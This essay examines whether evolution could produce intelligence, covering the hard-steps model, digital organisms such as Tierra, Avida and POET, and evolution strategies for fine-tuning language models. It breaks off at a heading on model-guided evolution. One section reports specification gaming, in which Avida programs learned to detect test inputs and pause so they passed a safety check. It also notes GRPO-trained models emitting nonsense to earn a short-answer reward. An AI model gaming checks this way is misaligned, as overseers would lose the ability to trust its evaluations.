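The spacing doesn't depend on how hard each step is. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) compares the steps to locks that somebody has to pick by trial and error, all within an hour. Suppose three locks would normally take 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare attempts that succeed, each takes about the same time, perhaps 15 to 20 minutes, and so would a lock that normally took a million years.

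*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) gives an example in which Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and humans appear 80% of the way through. If humans are the last of n hard steps, then n / (n + 1) = 0.8, so n = 4. The steps should fall about 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years after the habitable period begins, leaving 1.1 billion years after the last one. Carter had assumed a habitable lifetime of 10 billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps.

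The model also limits how many hard steps there could have been. The chance that the last of n steps comes within the first 80% of the available time is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps, which matches Hanson's figure, but about one in five billion for a hundred. This rules out hundreds of hard steps in a row, but evolution could still have needed extreme luck, because four steps with a chance of 10⁻²⁵⁰ each would make intelligence a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ event.

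The timing of the hard steps matters for AI. Shulman thinks it unlikely that more than one has happened since primates appeared, because hard steps should be far apart. Earlier hard steps may include the origin of life and of complex cells, which engineers don't need to repeat.

Shulman and Bostrom describe one kind of luck that can't be detected with the model. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only a rare design can be extended to human-level intelligence, and whichever design comes first crowds out the rest. Most planets would then never evolve human-level intelligence. On those that did, the dates would look just as they do on Earth.

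### How improbable were the steps?

Carter's argument leaves open how improbable the steps were. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate this for four of them: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They had no good prior estimate of how long each step should take, so they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the fossil dates, correcting for the selection effect.

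Their starting assumptions gave an 18% probability that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence. Taking the fossil dates into account reduced this probability to 0.03%. It also gave an 89% probability that the chance is below 10⁻²⁴, which is low enough that we could be alone in the observable universe.

These numbers depend heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. Fossil dates can show that a step was not very quick, but they fit a slow step and an extremely slow one equally well. If no step could take longer than about four billion years on average, the same four-step model would give even odds that the chance of intelligence is above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reasonably consider such a tight limit hard to justify, but their result mostly reflects how much weight they gave to extremely slow steps before considering the fossil dates.

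Accepting SIA would reverse their result and imply that intelligence is common. They object that it would also make some bizarre ideas hard to refute, such as the theory that every planet has an immense number of copies "on other planes".

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. These events are on average 0.84 billion years apart and fairly evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts. Each also seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason to think they were improbable.

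But an event can look unique for other reasons. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. For example, the ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them. The first lineage to take a step may also fill the available niche and stop others from following.

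Mills and colleagues attribute our late arrival to the slow rise of oxygen. People need air with at least 53% of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of Earth's history.

They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative works only if the rise of oxygen was likely. If it wasn't, intelligence would still have depended on luck, but in geology rather than biology. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also tested a version of their model in which intelligence had to wait for oxygen. In that version, there was still a more than 60% probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was below one in a trillion, though this result depends on the same generous upper limit.

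Watson accepts that the planet caused long delays and adds them to Carter's model. If the delays total 1.5 billion years, the expected date of the last step becomes (nT + 1.5) / (n + 1), in billions of years, and the best fit falls from four steps to between two and three. He suggests oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells as the earlier steps. He still counts humans as a hard step, because he sees no basic reason a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years. But 500 million years is less than a tenth of Earth's habitable lifetime. A wait of that length is consistent with a step that usually takes several hundred million years, which would not be hard in Carter's sense.

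Telescope observations may help settle this. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough, whereas Watson expects astronomers will almost certainly find none produced by life.

### How much of the evolutionary argument survives

Under SIA, the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve is close to certain. But the evidence from octopuses, crows and fossils adds almost nothing to that certainty, so the argument is only as convincing as SIA.

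Under SSA, Shulman and Bostrom find mixed evidence, with perhaps moderate support for the premise, and that still seems about right. The evidence is good for the evolution from early nervous systems to animals as clever as crows, and the 2025 bird studies have strengthened it. It is much weaker for the first nervous systems, which may have been unusually easy to build on, and for the step from clever animals to humans.

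A hard final step would increase the computation needed to repeat evolution by an unknown amount. Erdil's allowance of up to six orders of magnitude for luck is a guess, because under SSA the evidence sets no limit on how improbable a single step could have been. Researchers could save a simulated population once it reached the level of apes and rerun only the last stage, but even that would almost certainly fail if the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

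This problem is less serious for the broader argument that, because evolution produced intelligence, engineers can build it by some method. Shulman notes that people have managed some things that are relatively hard for evolution, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues include language in their final step, and developers have trained machines on human writing to use language fluently. Even if that step was very hard for evolution, engineers have found a way around at least part of it.

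## Digital organisms: what evolves when programs copy themselves

Since around 1990, researchers have run evolution on computers, using short programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. These digital organisms have evolved some clever tricks, but nothing close to a mind. The experiments are much smaller than a rerun of a billion years of evolution, which nobody has tried.

### Tierra and its parasites

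*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) described one of the first such worlds, a simulated computer called Tierra whose memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray, a biologist, started it with a single program of 80 instructions. The program finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, claims that much free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.

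In Tierra, each program gets a short slice of processor time in turn. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It mostly deletes the oldest, but programs that make errors are deleted sooner. A random bit flips about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions. Tierra has no fitness function, so a program's success depends only on how many copies it leaves.

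Programs can't overwrite each other's code, but they can run it, and parasites soon evolved that relied on this. One flipped bit can make a program treat a point near its middle as its end, so its offspring has only 45 instructions and no copying routine. The offspring can still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine. Programs resistant to these parasites evolved next, followed by a parasite that got round the resistance. Other programs evolved to capture a parasite's processor time and use it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct.

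Ray designed none of these relationships. But success in Tierra depended only on copying, and all of them are ways to copy with less code or with another program's processor time. Ray had hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of complex animal appeared in a geologically short time, but he acknowledged that Tierra fell far short of it.

### Avida and the hardest function

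Avida, a later system, gives its programs tasks besides copying themselves. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to trace how a complex ability evolves. Each population had 3,600 programs on a grid, and each new copy replaced a neighbour or its own parent. The ancestral program had 50 instructions, of which 15 were needed for copying and the rest did nothing. It averaged about one mutation every four or five copies.

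A program received processor time in proportion to its length, multiplied by a reward for each logic function it performed. Each function takes one or two 32-bit strings, A and B, and produces another. A program got the reward only if all 32 output bits were correct, and only once per function in its life. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic, so programs could perform the other functions only by using it.

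| Function | Output bit is 1 where | Fewest nand operations | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | A and B are both 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | A or B is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | A and B are both 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

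After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU, the hardest function. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, although on average they produced almost twice as many different genomes.

Removing the reward for one or two of the simpler functions made little difference. The team tried all 36 ways of doing this, with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every one, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. Evolving EQU therefore required some simpler functions to build on, but no particular one was essential.

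In one population that the team studied closely, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its instructions for the task, 22 of which also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but only because selection had already assembled most of the parts for other purposes. Researchers call such useful intermediate stages stepping stones.

Some of the steps towards EQU were harmful. The line that led to EQU in this population went through 111 steps, and 18 of them made a program less fit than its parent. Most of the losses were below 3%, but two mutations cut fitness by more than half. One of these disabled NAND. Only two programs ever carried that mutation, yet the next mutation in the line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. Across the 23 successful populations, five lines had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU, and in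 three of them EQU depended on that mutation. A search that always discarded the worse candidate would have missed those three routes to EQU.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions that lead to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. This is a good answer for biology, but it is less help to someone who wants to evolve intelligence. The experimenters knew their target and could list simpler functions to reward, while nobody has such a list for reasoning.

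### High scores without the ability

Writing the list would be only part of the job, because selection favours whatever scores well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories of programs and simulated creatures that scored well in ways their designers never intended. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further.

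Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He had the system test each mutant separately and delete any that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance.

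Another team evolved neural networks that were supposed to learn during their lives which foods were poisonous. The best networks made almost no use of information about the food itself. The team had always alternated food and poison, so a network could get a perfect record by treating each item as the opposite of the last one.

Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submitted stories, so the collection can't show how often this happens, though they think it is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. Such loopholes are a problem for Shulman and Bostrom's idea of saving computation by selecting for intelligence directly. In these three cases, somebody noticed the loophole and closed it. A test of general intelligence would have to be much broader, and its loopholes would be harder to spot.

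### Why new complexity stops appearing

*TerraLingua* (2026) defines open-ended evolution as evolution that keeps producing new and increasingly complex results without settling down. Researchers still don't fully agree on a definition, according to *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Scientific American describes life on Earth as the only system known to evolve this way. In *What's holding artificial life back from open-ended evolution?*, Dolson, Vostinar and Ofria report a general consensus that artificial systems lack some element of nature's continuing innovation.

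One reason digital evolution stalls is that the worlds don't change. Once an Avida program performs all nine functions, it has nothing left to gain except faster copying. Mutation also limits how long a genome can get, because a longer one picks up more errors each time it is copied. Two Tierra communities died out after their programs had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate stayed the same. A population can also get stuck on a mediocre design if every small change makes it worse.

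Measuring open-endedness has proved difficult too. In 1992 Mark Bedau proposed a set of statistics for it, and an artificial world called Geb later passed the strictest version of the test. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, point out that such worlds still looked nothing like nature. Creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, but little else happened.

### Rewarding novelty and evolving the problems

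Stanley and Lehman's novelty search drops the goal to keep the search from getting stuck. It compares each candidate's behaviour with an archive of earlier behaviours and keeps the candidates that differ most. When they applied it to simulated two-legged robots that couldn't walk, it produced robots that walked better, on average, than those bred for walking. A clumsy movement that would later lead to a good gait could survive because it was new. But a fixed world limits how many kinds of new behaviour the search can find.

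Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, therefore let the world evolve as well. POET starts with one flat obstacle course and one neural network that controls a two-legged walker. It then repeats three steps:

1. It randomly alters courses whose walkers are doing well, and keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
2. It improves each walker on its own course with an evolution strategy, which tries small random changes to the network and moves towards those that score best.
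3. It tests walkers on each other's courses, and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

In one run, a walker on flat ground shuffled in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with low stumps, where it gradually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training, it scored 349 there, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. When Wang and colleagues turned these transfers off, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest class.

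POET's developers also trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had invented and solved. A score of 230 counts as success, and the best of five attempts on each course scored below 40. The walkers stopped in front of the first difficult obstacle because they lost 100 points for falling. Training on a sequence of steadily harder courses, with the same amount of computation, often worked for the easier of POET's courses but not for the harder ones.

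The comparison favours POET, because all the test courses were ones it had already solved. POET isn't guaranteed to solve a course chosen by someone else, which is a serious limitation if the goal is intelligence. Its world was also very simple. Clune (2019) admits in *AI-GAs* that the courses could vary only in roughness and in the size of their gaps and obstacles, so POET could not produce very different kinds of walker.

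Competition is another way to keep the problem changing. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a shared memory. A language model wrote the mutations. Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists that each beat only about 28% of a set of 294 human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all its predecessors, later ones did better against the human-written programs. But separate runs became more alike in behaviour, apparently converging on one all-purpose strategy. This is useful for producing a strong player but close to the opposite of open-ended evolution. The pressure to change also weakens over time, because each new opponent is a smaller share of a growing list.

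### Starting from random code

Tierra and Avida each begin with a hand-written program that can copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead filled a memory with random programs that could overwrite each other, and self-copying programs tended to appear without any fitness function.

Generating programs at random can find the first self-copier with far fewer programs than letting programs interact. In *BFF* (2026), Knierim, Versari and colleagues report that interaction took about 5 million programs on average, while random generation took only 94,000 when about half of the bytes were useful. A self-copier still needed interaction to spread. At least in simple programming languages, starting replication is easy, and the difficult part comes afterward.

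Self-copying doesn't seem to lead to open-endedness either. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) compared 262,144 sets of rules for cellular automata, which are grids whose cells change according to the state of their neighbours. It found almost no correlation between self-replication and a score for open-endedness, though the score measures only how novel the patterns look.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) divided 524,288 random 32-byte programs into 32 groups. Each group had its own polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic or a cubic, on a processor with no multiplication instruction. Programs that gave correct answers got more chances to interact with others, but they still had to evolve a way to copy themselves.

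The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. More compact copiers then replaced them, which left room for arithmetic. Without contact between groups, populations solved nothing beyond linear polynomials. When 5% of interactions drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easy tasks spread to other groups and became the starting point for solutions to harder tasks.

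Giving a single task the whole population, 32 times as many programs, did not make up for the lack of other tasks, and neither did giving partial credit for nearly right answers. Cicala and colleagues also tried setting the tasks one after another, from easy to hard. On quadratics and cubics, this worked markedly worse than following an order they had traced through the family trees of successful programs. Together with POET, this suggests that the steadily harder tests Shulman and Bostrom proposed may not be enough, because the useful order isn't always from easy to hard.

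When the system copied the programs instead of leaving them to copy themselves, they had all 32 bytes free for calculation and solved more of the hard arithmetic tasks. Someone who wants evolution to produce capable programs may do better to leave out self-copying, even though it is lifelike.

### Too little computing, or a missing principle?

All of these organisms are far from reasoning. EQU compares two strings of bits, and Lenski and colleagues wrote a program that does the same in 19 instructions. A POET walker has about 2,800 adjustable numbers and no memory, and it doesn't learn while it walks. The agents in *TerraLingua* can do far more, but they are language models whose abilities come from training on human writing rather than from evolution in their simulated world.

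The roboticist Rodney Brooks has offered both main explanations for the gap. In *The relationship between matter and life* (2001), he wrote that artificial life could not match the complexity of the simplest organisms, and attributed this partly to the weak computers of its early years. In a talk the following year, *Living Machines*, he asked whether researchers were missing something fundamental about how living things are organised.

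The shortage of computing is certainly real. Each Avida population in the 2003 experiment executed about 10¹⁰ instructions:

3,600 programs × 30 instructions per time step × 100,000 time steps ≈ 10¹⁰.

A run by Cicala and colleagues could use up to about 10¹⁵ instructions, while Cotra's estimate for the evolution of animal brains is 10⁴¹ FLOP. An instruction isn't quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference hardly matters across a gap of 26 orders of magnitude. So nobody can say that artificial evolution has been tried at anything like nature's scale and failed.

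Stanley and colleagues favour the view that a principle is missing. They argue that the usual account of selection and competition explains evolution after the fact but isn't enough for a programmer to write an algorithm that keeps producing novelty. They suspect such an algorithm could be fairly simple.

The experiments give them some support. More search was not enough for the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU or for the large populations working on a single polynomial, but a better arrangement of problems helped. Artificial worlds also tend to stagnate before the computer time runs out, so running the same world for longer is unlikely to be enough. But what is missing may be a world rich enough to keep producing new problems, and simulating one could take far more computing than anyone has yet used.

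## Evolution strategies: training neural networks by random variation

POET's walkers learned through an evolution strategy, a type of evolutionary algorithm. It changes a neural network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, but not the network's structure. In 2017 OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train networks to play video games, and since 2025 several groups have applied the method to language models with billions of weights. It can handle far larger systems than Tierra or Avida can, but it reproduces much less of natural evolution.

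### One step, worked through

The modern version keeps one network and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the network n times and add a small random amount to every weight in each copy.
2. Run each copy on the task and record its score.
3. Multiply each copy's random changes by its score, and average the results.
4. Shift the original network's weights a little in that direction, and throw the copies away.

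Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

new θ = θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

Here θ is the list of weights, and ε₁ is the first copy's list of random numbers, one for each weight. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first copy has weights θ + σε₁, where the noise scale σ sets the size of the changes, and its score is F₁. The learning rate α sets how far the network's weights move.

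Suppose a network has two weights, currently w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, and its score is 10 − (w₁ − 3)² − (w₂ − 1)². The best weights are 3 and 1, but the algorithm uses only the scores. Let σ be 0.1, and let every random number be 1 or −1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Random numbers ε | Weights of the copy | Score F |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 2.1) | 5.18 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.9, 1.9) | 4.78 |
| (1, −1) | (1.1, 1.9) | 5.58 |
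| (−1, 1) | (0.9, 2.1) | 4.38 |

For the first weight, the sum is 5.18 − 4.78 + 5.58 − 4.38 = 1.6. For the second, it is 5.18 − 4.78 − 5.58 + 4.38 = −0.8. Dividing both by nσ, which is 0.4, gives (4, −2). If α is 0.1, the weights move to 1.4 and 1.8, and the score rises from 5 to 6.8.

Calculus gives the same answer. The gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises with each weight, is exactly (4, −2) at the starting point. These four perturbations were chosen to be tidy, and truly random ones match the gradient only on average. To see why they do, call the gradient g. For small σ,

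F(θ + σε) ≈ F(θ) + σ(g · ε),

where g · ε means each slope times its random number, added up. Now multiply by ε/σ and average over many draws. The first term disappears, because the random numbers average zero. In the second, products of two different weights' random numbers also average zero, while the square of any one number averages 1, which leaves g. With a larger σ, the average is the gradient of a blurred score, one averaged over all the nearby networks.

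### Why more weights mean more noise

With only a few copies, the products that should cancel out don't. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out the effect for a score that changes linearly with the weights. If the network has d weights, a typical step moves it a distance α in the useful direction and

α × √((d − 1) / n)

at right angles to it. For two weights and four copies, the sideways movement is half the useful movement. For 7 billion weights and 30 copies, it is about 15,000 times the useful movement.

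*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this makes the plain method ineffective and unstable for language models. But sideways movement does little harm if it barely affects the score. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a simple model that receives every input twice, and so has twice as many weights. The problem is no harder, and the algorithm behaves exactly as before once the noise scale and learning rate are halved. The difficulty depends on the number of independent directions that matter to the task, which can be far smaller than the number of weights.

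### When it beats calculating the gradient

Backpropagation, the usual way to get a gradient, works backwards through every operation in the network, so each operation must have a usable slope. An evolution strategy needs only a score for the network's performance, so it can train networks that round their numbers to integers, or systems that include an ordinary program.

Many scores, such as points in a game, have no slope either. Reinforcement learning handles this by randomising the network's actions and making those that preceded a high score more likely. But when the reward arrives after a thousand actions, it is hard to tell which of them led to it, and the noise in the estimated gradient grows with the number of actions. An evolution strategy makes one random change to the weights and keeps it for the whole game, so a longer game does not add this noise.

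The method also works well across many computers. If they all start from the same random seeds, each can regenerate the others' perturbations, so they need to exchange only one score per copy instead of a number for every weight. Skipping backpropagation saves about two-thirds of the computation per game and a good deal of memory.

### From one offspring to 1,440 processor cores

Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began developing evolution strategies in Berlin in the 1960s. Rechenberg's original method compared one parent with one mutated offspring and kept the better of the two. Later versions made many offspring and moved the parent to the centre of the best ones. The version above uses every copy, and *Center-of-Mass Interpretation of Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes its update as a move towards the population's centre of mass, with each copy weighted by its reward.

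Other researchers evolved the network's structure as well as its weights. The best-known method is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. It starts with minimal networks, and mutations add neurons and connections or change weights. Each new connection gets a serial number so that the program can match corresponding parts when it combines two networks to produce offspring. A new structure usually works badly until its weights adapt, so NEAT groups similar networks into species, and each network competes mainly within its own species. NEAT worked well on small control problems such as balancing two poles on a moving cart.

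The 2017 OpenAI experiments used fixed network structures again, with more computing power. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine, and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. In some runs the humanoid learned to walk sideways or backwards, which the team never saw with the reinforcement learning method it used for comparison.

They also trained networks on 51 Atari games, for an hour each on 720 cores. The evolution strategy scored higher than A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method that had trained for a day, on 23 games and lower on 28. Some of the gaps were huge. The evolution strategy scored 11,200 on Kangaroo, where A3C scored about 100, but only 9.5 on Breakout, where A3C scored 552. It used about three times as many frames of play as A3C, but roughly the same amount of computation. On the harder walking and hopping tasks, it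 needed up to eight times as much experience as reinforcement learning. That is acceptable when simulation takes little compute and many processors are available, but it makes the method poorly suited to training a real robot.

### Language models and a population of 30

Few people expected the method to work on language models, which have about a thousand times as many weights. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tried it on seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. It used only 30 copies per step, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used a thousand or more. The models had already gone through normal training on text, and the evolution strategy fine-tuned them for Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 80 from 2, 5, 7 and 10 with 7 × 10 + 2 × 5.

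The comparison method was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model write several answers to each question, then uses gradients to make the better-than-average ones more likely. The evolution strategy did better on all seven models, raising accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO.

That lead has not held up well. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO did slightly better on most of them. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) used a newer model with 4 billion weights, and the evolution strategy was ahead on all four of its tasks after 300 steps. The table gives accuracy on Countdown, using the better GRPO setting where there were two.

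| Experiment | Model | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 37.6% | 15.2% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 74.5% | 78.6% |

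On the Llama model, the two groups got nearly the same result from the evolution strategy but very different results from GRPO. Much of the evolution strategy's original lead probably came from GRPO runs that worked poorly. Even so, matching a standard method with 30 random perturbations of a billion or more weights is surprising.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols unless the team added a penalty for straying from the original model. The evolution strategy never did this, even without the penalty. The team suggests that the evolution strategy is harder to cheat because it rewards a whole group of similar networks, so a trick that depends on exact weights will fail in most of them. That could be right, but the evidence comes from one narrow task, and digital evolution has found many loopholes elsewhere.

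### Why so few copies are enough

One proposed explanation is that many good solutions lie close to a large trained model's weights. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many random changes to such a model's weights improve it at some task, and that these improvements become more common as models grow. Choosing the best of many random changes was enough to improve a model, and combining several good ones helped further. But *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat those gains on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. It added a random bias to the model's outputs, then selected and voted among the results. The benefit may therefore come from trying varied answers rather than from anything special about nearby weights.

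The experiments by Dailey and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution strategies work by finding good copies. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per step. Partway through training, every copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Salimans and colleagues had thought it crucial that some copies score better than the original.

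This happens because random perturbations of so many weights all have almost exactly the same length, so they all do similar damage. The differences between their scores still show which directions are less bad. Averaging 30 perturbations cancels much of the sideways movement. With the settings used here, the resulting step is only about an eleventh as long as each perturbation, which is short enough to avoid most of the damage. When the team used smaller perturbations, some copies beat the original, but training made less progress because the differences in score were too small to distinguish from noise. Following only the best copy's direction also worked less well than averaging.

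The number of copies needed also depends on the score. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that earlier work succeeded with a single pair of perturbations when the score was fine-grained, while a score that only marks answers right or wrong seemed to need about 30.

### EGGROLL and populations of a million

Giving every copy its own random change to every weight is slow, because the processor has to fetch or generate billions of extra numbers for each copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced a faster method called EGGROLL. A neural network stores most of its weights in large tables. To perturb a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, EGGROLL multiplies one random column by one random row, which takes 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. Each perturbation is very restricted,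 but averaging thousands of them produces an update without that restriction. EGGROLL made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations.

The shortcut makes the estimated gradient only slightly less accurate. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that, for a table of this size, it increases the estimate's variance by 0.098%, at least when the score is close to linear. They also halved the number of tests needed per perturbation, which improved results in 11 of 14 experiments on models of up to 14 billion weights.

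On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 35% accuracy when trained with EGGROLL and 23% when trained with GRPO, using the same hardware and time. EGGROLL did better partly because it could generate 1,024 answers at once, while GRPO could generate only 64. Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to fine-tune a 14-billion-weight model on 32 graphics processors for 12 hours. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 13% to 30%. GRPO needed too much memory to run in this setting.

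Their most unusual experiment started from random weights instead of a trained model. They used EGGROLL to train a small language model, made entirely of 8-bit integers, to predict text one character at a time. With 1,048,576 copies of the model per step, its error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of similar dimensions trained by plain gradient descent. But EGGROLL took about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was trained without the improved forms of gradient descent that developers normally use.

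### Broader answers and forgotten skills

Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies change a model differently, even when they reach similar accuracy. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared them on mathematics problems, using models of up to 32 billion weights. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually did better when given one attempt at each problem. When given about two or more, models trained with the evolution strategy were more likely to solve it at least once. With enough attempts, some models did worse after reinforcement learning than before it, because their answers had become too alike.

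Hayes works in the same laboratory as Qiu, but an unconnected group found the same pattern. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO raised single-attempt accuracy on a set of hard mathematics tests from 47.7% to 52.9%, while the evolution strategy raised it to 49.9%. With 32 attempts, the evolution strategy led by 78.9% to 78.0%. That difference is small, but it is enough to matter for problems where a computer can check many attempts.

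Findings differ more on what the models forget. Abdi and colleagues found that when a model was trained on Countdown, its score on a test of everyday reasoning fell about 10% from its best, and kept falling after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. GRPO caused no such loss. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, training on four tasks in turn lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 77.5% to 73.8% but made it better at following instructions.

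Hoy and colleagues blame the sideways movement. It hardly affects performance on the training task, so training doesn't correct it and it builds up like a random walk. The evolution strategy moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, closely matching their prediction. Ba and colleagues also measured much larger movements but found that other skills mostly survived. They think the earlier losses came from overfitting to a small set of training examples. Fewer steps and more varied examples may prevent most of the damage, though the random walk is part of the method.

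### How much of natural evolution is left

The method keeps random variation and uses scores to guide the next step, but it has no lineages. The copies never reproduce, and all of them are discarded after each step. Harmful changes therefore can't survive for a few generations and become stepping stones, as some did in Avida. There are no rivals or parasites, and the task stays fixed unless something like POET changes it. NEAT, by contrast, let structures grow and kept separate species alive, and later systems evolve whole programs.

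Sarkar and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the average update approaches the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. An evolution strategy is therefore best understood as a noisy way of following the gradient without calculating it. The Sudoku result shows that this is very different from natural selection. If every offspring is worse than its parent, selecting the best one still lowers performance, but an evolution strategy can use those same offspring to improve.

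So it would be surprising if an evolution strategy produced abilities that gradient descent could not, and nobody has shown that one has. The best candidate for such a case is the smallest model that Qiu and colleagues tested, with 0.5 billion weights. It scored 14.4% on Countdown after training with the evolution strategy but only 0.5% after GRPO, probably because GRPO almost never found a right answer to reinforce. But other researchers got far better results with GRPO on the next larger models, and gradient descent could also teach a small model from worked examples. The integer network is better evidence that the method is convenient, since the method needs no slopes, but predicting characters is not a new ability.

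Nearly all the language-model results also depend on gradient descent, which had already trained the models on human writing before random variation began. They show that random variation can adjust an intelligent system with little computing, which is much easier than producing one. The experiment that trained a very small model from scratch is closer to what evolution did, and it needed 180 times the computing.

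## Evolution guided by language models

Tierra, Avida and evolution strategies change programs or weights at random, and most random changes to a program break it or achieve nothing. A language model trained on code can suggest edits that are far more likely to work, and several systems now use one to generate mutations. The model reads programs that have scored well and writes a modified version. An automatic test scores the new program, and an archive keeps programs that are good or usefully different.

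### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

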